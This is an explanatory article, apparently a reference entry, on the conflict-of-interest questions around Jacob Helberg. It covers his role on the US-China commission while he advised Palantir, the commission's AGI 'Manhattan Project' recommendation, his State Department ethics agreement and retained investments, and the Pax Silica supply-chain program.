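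Helberg spent most of the statement on subjects other than TikTok. He argued that because China has four times the population of the United States, it could have four times the economy and "maybe four times our military" if it merely caught up in technology. He concluded that American policy should aim for dominance, since "parity means the West is losing". He described AI as a "factory for intelligence" that could find a weakness in a computer system, predict a chess move or "locate tanks in a satellite image".

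The last example is close to what Palantir's Maven system does. When Helberg told Congress's advisory body that the United States could not deter a major war without superior technology, he worked for a company that sold some of it. Listeners who had not read his biography would have wanted to know that, even though he was not recommending a product and anyone explaining military AI might have chosen the same example.

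The failure to disclose was small and fairly common in Washington, and it is the easiest of the criticisms to uphold. Helberg could have met Amey's standard with one sentence of disclosure, without giving up his job, his seat or his opinions.

### The recommendation to race for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the commission published its annual report to Congress. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. This case involves the most money of the three and the most direct use of Helberg's official role.

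The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch funding and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give AI-related items a "DX Rating", the highest rating in the Pentagon's system for deciding which orders suppliers must fill first.

Helberg was involved in the process that led to the AGI recommendation. It appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that draws on the February hearing he had co-chaired. However, none of that hearing's three panels was about AGI, and no public source establishes who proposed or drafted the recommendation. After publication he promoted it to the press, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Reuters identified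 him as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

The evidence for that claim was thin. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commission itself concluded in the report that the United States led the world in AI models. A country in the lead may reasonably want a crash program to stay ahead, but that lead does not show that China was racing toward AGI.

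Recommending an expensive program on weak evidence makes people suspect a private interest. Yahoo Finance's *This Week in AI* raised the possibility of self-interest and mentioned Helberg's job. The commission's usual stance on China is a simpler explanation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the commission as generally hardline on China and prone to aggressive proposals, many of which nobody acts on, so it could have recommended an AGI race without Palantir's influence.

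The voting record also makes it unlikely that Helberg imposed the AGI program on unwilling colleagues. All twelve commissioners, appointed by both parties, approved the report, and Helberg had one vote like everyone else. Their chairman, Cleveland (2024), explained in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that they had also voted on which ten of the 32 recommendations were the most important, and the AGI program was among those ten. Two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were discussing the report with Axios (2025) the following February, after Helberg had left. However, unanimous approval of the whole report does not show how strongly each member supported the AGI program, and a persuasive commissioner can influence how others vote.

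It is also uncertain how much Palantir would have gained. The program would mainly have benefited companies that train the largest models or own the data centers, and Palantir does neither. The words "and others" could have covered Palantir, and more federal spending on AI would probably have produced more work for a company that helps agencies use it. But a huge AGI program could also have competed with Palantir's products for money. Six days before the report came out, Gallagher, by then Palantir's head of defense, warned against complacency in the AI race, but he was promoting a different idea from the AGI program. Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China* (2024) reported his suggestion that the Defense Department could automate its processes with software and AI, and spend the savings on more critical military capabilities.

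Helberg's investments may have mattered more than his job. In May 2025 he declared stakes in OpenAI, Anduril and SpaceX, as Bloomberg Tax reported. OpenAI was one of the leading AI companies that the commission wanted the government to fund, so an investor in it would have had a more direct interest in the recommendation than an adviser to Palantir. It is unclear whether Helberg owned the OpenAI stake in November 2024. If he did, he should have disclosed it to his fellow commissioners and stayed out of the AGI item. The eleven other members supported the report, so the recommendation would probably have gone to Congress anyway.

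## What changed when he joined the State Department

When Helberg joined the executive branch, he became subject to Section 208 of the federal criminal code, which forbids officials to work on government decisions that would affect their own finances. No rule so strict had applied to him at the China commission, where he could advise Congress while working for Palantir.

### How the ethics rules work

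An official breaks section 208 only by taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" while knowing of a financial interest on which the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect". A particular matter may be a contract with one company, or a rule for a small, identifiable group of companies, such as makers of chip-making equipment. A policy for the whole economy is too broad to count.

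The law also treats some other people's interests as the official's own. This matters for Helberg because his husband, Keith Rabois, is a managing director at Khosla Ventures and used to be a partner at Founders Fund. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) quotes the Office of Government Ethics as saying it analyzes a spouse's asset "as if the employee owns it".

A separate regulation normally bars officials, for a year after leaving a company, from working on any matter to which the company is a party, such as a contract or a lawsuit, unless the department authorizes an exception. President Biden's ethics order made his appointees promise to stay out of such matters for two years, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, as IBTimes UK reported.

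To apply these rules, ethics officials review the assets, income and outside positions a nominee reports, looking for anything the new job might affect. The nominee then signs an ethics agreement. Selling an asset ends the conflict, while recusal lets the official keep the asset but stay out of the decision, so recusal works only if someone notices in time that the decision affects the asset. After confirmation, the official certifies in writing that he or she has kept the agreement.

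### From nomination to confirmation

Trump announced on 10 December 2024 that he had chosen Helberg for the post then called under secretary for economic growth, energy, and the environment. Helberg signed his ethics agreement, the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Undertakings* (2025), on 5 May 2025.

In the agreement, Helberg promised to resign as Karp's senior adviser "upon confirmation", so he still held the job at the time. The agreement is better evidence than the headline in which Bloomberg Tax called him a former adviser, so he probably stayed at Palantir until about October 2025.

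At Helberg's confirmation hearing on 10 June, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, raised the ethics agreement in her opening remarks, according to the committee's transcript, *Nominations* (2025). She said that Beijing was working to outcompete the United States in space technology, renewable energy and AI, and that Helberg's agreement listed the same sectors as potential conflicts. She wanted to know how he could counter China if he had to recuse himself or avoid meetings on these topics. Helberg did not address the question in his opening statement, which followed.

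Shaw, writing two days later, reported that there had been "no substantial discussion" of Helberg's conflicts at the hearing. The subject did come up, but Shaheen was concerned that the steps Helberg took to prevent conflicts would leave him unable to do the job, whereas Shaw was concerned that his work would benefit his investments. It is hard to satisfy both of them, because each recusal that addresses Shaw's concern takes Helberg away from a subject he was chosen to work on.

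The State Department's ethics official had advised that recusals would "not substantially limit" Helberg's ability to perform his essential duties. That advice relied on the agreement's list of work he expected to do, which included oil and gas exports, critical minerals, sanctions and China's status at the World Trade Organization. The list did not mention AI, which became his main project. Five weeks after the agreement, Helberg told senators that a secure technology supply chain would be the department's "overarching framework" for economic policy, and described AI as a force that was already making some nations richer than others.

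The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took up his nomination on 17 September in a block of thirteen, according to its *Business Meeting* (2025). The full Senate confirmed him on 7 October.

### What he agreed to sell and what he kept

Helberg's Palantir shares were worth between $100,001 and $250,000, according to the Revolving Door Project, citing his 2025 disclosure report. Some online sources give the range in millions rather than thousands, which cannot be right because the highest category on the federal form is "over $50,000,000".

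Even at the top of the range, Helberg's Palantir holding was less than a quarter of one percent of the assets in his report, which the Revolving Door Project puts at $112 million or more. Alexander Alden, a Palantir employee whom Trump nominated as ambassador to Azerbaijan, declared far more Palantir stock, between $5 million and $25 million, according to NOTUS's *New Trump Diplomatic Nominee Is a Palantir Multimillionaire*. Helberg stated in the agreement that he had no stock options or other equity in the company. The shares alone therefore gave him little reason to favor Palantir, although his salary may have mattered more.

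The table shows his main undertakings.

| Interest | What Helberg agreed to do | How long he must stay out of related decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir shares | Sell within 90 days of confirmation | Until he sells them |
| Palantir post | Resign on confirmation | One year, for matters to which Palantir is a party |
| Other shares and funds listed for sale | Sell within 90 days, together with Rabois | Until they sell them |
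| Rabois's job at Khosla Ventures | No change | As long as Rabois works there |
| Rabois's interests in Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures funds | Rabois keeps them | As long as he holds them |

The list of assets for sale fills seventeen pages. It includes shares in Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin; stakes in funds run by Sequoia and Greylock; and shares in private companies such as Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats.

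The retained interests fill another seventeen pages. Besides the stakes in OpenAI, Anduril and SpaceX, they include stakes in Elon Musk's Boring Company and Neuralink. According to the agreement, the interests came through Rabois's work. Khosla Ventures and Founders Fund gave him equity and "carried interest", a share of a fund's profits, in funds that own parts of these companies. This doesn't change what Helberg must avoid under section 208, but it helps explain why the couple kept the interests, since a share in a private fund's future profits is much harder to sell than Microsoft stock.

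A few companies appear on both lists, including Varda Space Industries, Hadrian Automation and Regent Craft. The couple had to sell the interests they held outside the retained funds, but could still profit from the same companies through those funds. The agreement also names 37 funds and other entities under the heading "No knowledge of holdings". Helberg can neither knowingly favor an investment he is unaware of nor recuse himself because of it.

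### The "heightened risk" clause

Shaw's article criticized Helberg for keeping hundreds of investments "despite admitting a heightened risk" of conflicts. In the agreement, Helberg acknowledged a "heightened risk of a conflict of interest" in matters involving AI software, space technology, cybersecurity, digital currencies, financial technology, renewable energy and several other sectors.

Much of the agreement is standard text. Another *Ethics Undertakings* (2025) from the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, for a nominee for ambassador to Romania, opens with the same promises about section 208. The ban on buying back assets without consulting ethics officials appears word for word in a third agreement from the office.

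By contrast, someone clearly wrote the "heightened risk" sentence for Helberg, though other nominees with large venture capital holdings may have signed something similar. The sentence is in the section on Rabois's investments, and its list of sectors follows the categories of companies in Rabois's funds. It is a warning about where conflicts are likely to arise, not an admission that Helberg had acted improperly.

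The list of sectors also leaves out defense technology, the category in which the agreement places Anduril. The omission does not free Helberg to work on Anduril's business, because a broader clause covers every company in the retained funds.

He also agreed to a screening process. He must give the State Department the information it needs, report any changes he learns of in the funds' investments, and follow the department's directions on when to recuse himself. He may not share nonpublic information with Rabois. Helberg remains personally responsible for spotting conflicts that the screeners miss.

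### What he certified

Officials have 90 days after confirmation to carry out their ethics agreements and another seven to certify that they have done so, which made Helberg's certification due by 12 January 2026. On his form, published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, he certified that he had made all the required sales on time and had stayed out of matters affecting the assets until he sold them. He also certified that he was still recusing himself where his own or Rabois's interests required it, and that he had received no waivers. If the form is accurate, he had sold his Palantir shares by early January 2026.

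Helberg gave 12 January 2025 as the filing date of his report on the sales. This is almost certainly a mistake, because he had not signed the agreement by then.

The form consists mostly of yes-or-no boxes. A deliberately false answer is a crime, which is a good reason to believe him about the sales and resignations, and those are also fairly easy to check. Recusals are harder to verify because the form does not list the meetings or decisions he avoided. It also records his position at only one moment, while he must recuse himself for as long as Rabois keeps the investments.

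Enforcement depends heavily on the Office of Government Ethics and on outside groups. If an official does not file, the office can notify the Senate or the White House, or post a public notice. In July 2025 the Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked it to act against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had not publicly filed his certification. Helberg did file one. However, IBTimes UK reported in March 2026 that the office had no director or chief of staff, which may have limited its ability to verify the answers.

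### Pax Silica

Helberg launched Pax Silica, a US-led program to build supply chains for AI that do not depend on China, on 12 December 2025. The program covers supply chains from minerals and energy to chips. Representatives of eight other countries took part in the launch, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. By July 2026, 22 other nations and the European Union had signed on, according to Seth (2026), who interviewed Helberg for the South China Morning Post.

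In March 2026 Helberg announced a fund that would draw on governments and companies to invest $4 trillion in energy, critical minerals and semiconductors. The US has so far pledged $250 million, less than 0.01% of that goal. According to the Revolving Door Project, Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and signatory countries such as Singapore, Sweden, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also expected to invest.

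Palantir is not among these investors, and neither are OpenAI, Anduril or SpaceX. There is no public evidence that any of the four takes part in Pax Silica in another way. They could still be involved, because the fund is also meant to use "leading private sector partners", and no full list of them appears to be public.

Some companies in Rabois's funds are in industries that Pax Silica is supposed to finance. Substrate is developing lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Mariana Minerals works on critical minerals, General Matter on nuclear fuel, and Crusoe on data centers and the power they need. Any of them could plausibly want money from such a fund or business from its members.

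Whether section 208 applies depends on what Helberg does. A declaration with other governments about secure supply chains affects so many industries that it is probably too broad to count as a particular matter. If the fund considered investing in Substrate, he would clearly have to recuse himself. A program for AI developers or lithography companies as a group would probably require recusal too, because the agreement covers matters affecting a "discrete and identifiable class of companies". SoftBank's role is harder to judge because it is OpenAI's partner in the Stargate data center project, but an investment by one partner does not necessarily affect the other.

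Helberg now faces weaker restrictions on matters involving Palantir than on those involving Rabois's funds. He has certified that he sold his Palantir shares, and the company is not among those listed in the retained funds. His one-year bar on matters involving his former employer ended by about October 2026. If Palantir sought a contract connected with Pax Silica today, he would no longer be automatically excluded, but he would still have to consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

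Critics object mainly to the retained investments. Shaw argues that companies in the portfolio stand to benefit from Helberg's work, and the Revolving Door Project points to the funds' many AI holdings. The State Department's answer, as set out in the agreement, is that Rabois may keep the interests as long as Helberg recuses himself and follows the screening process. Helberg does not appear to have given a fuller public reply.

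The critics reasonably argue that the arrangement is risky, but they have not shown that he broke it. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence against Todd Blanche, the second-highest official at the Justice Department. ProPublica found that Blanche owned at least $159,000 in crypto-related assets when he shut down investigations into crypto companies. The Revolving Door Project identified no comparable decision by Helberg in the profile it published ten months after his confirmation.

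Seth's interview with Helberg shows how difficult the boundary can be to draw. The Commerce Department had temporarily barred foreign nationals from using two models made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Helberg defended the restrictions as protection against cyberattacks, saying "we undertook a process" to release the technology safely. He may have meant the whole administration, and he could defend the decision publicly without having helped make it. But if he did help, his department's screeners should have asked whether restricting Anthropic would directly benefit OpenAI, and therefore his husband's investments.
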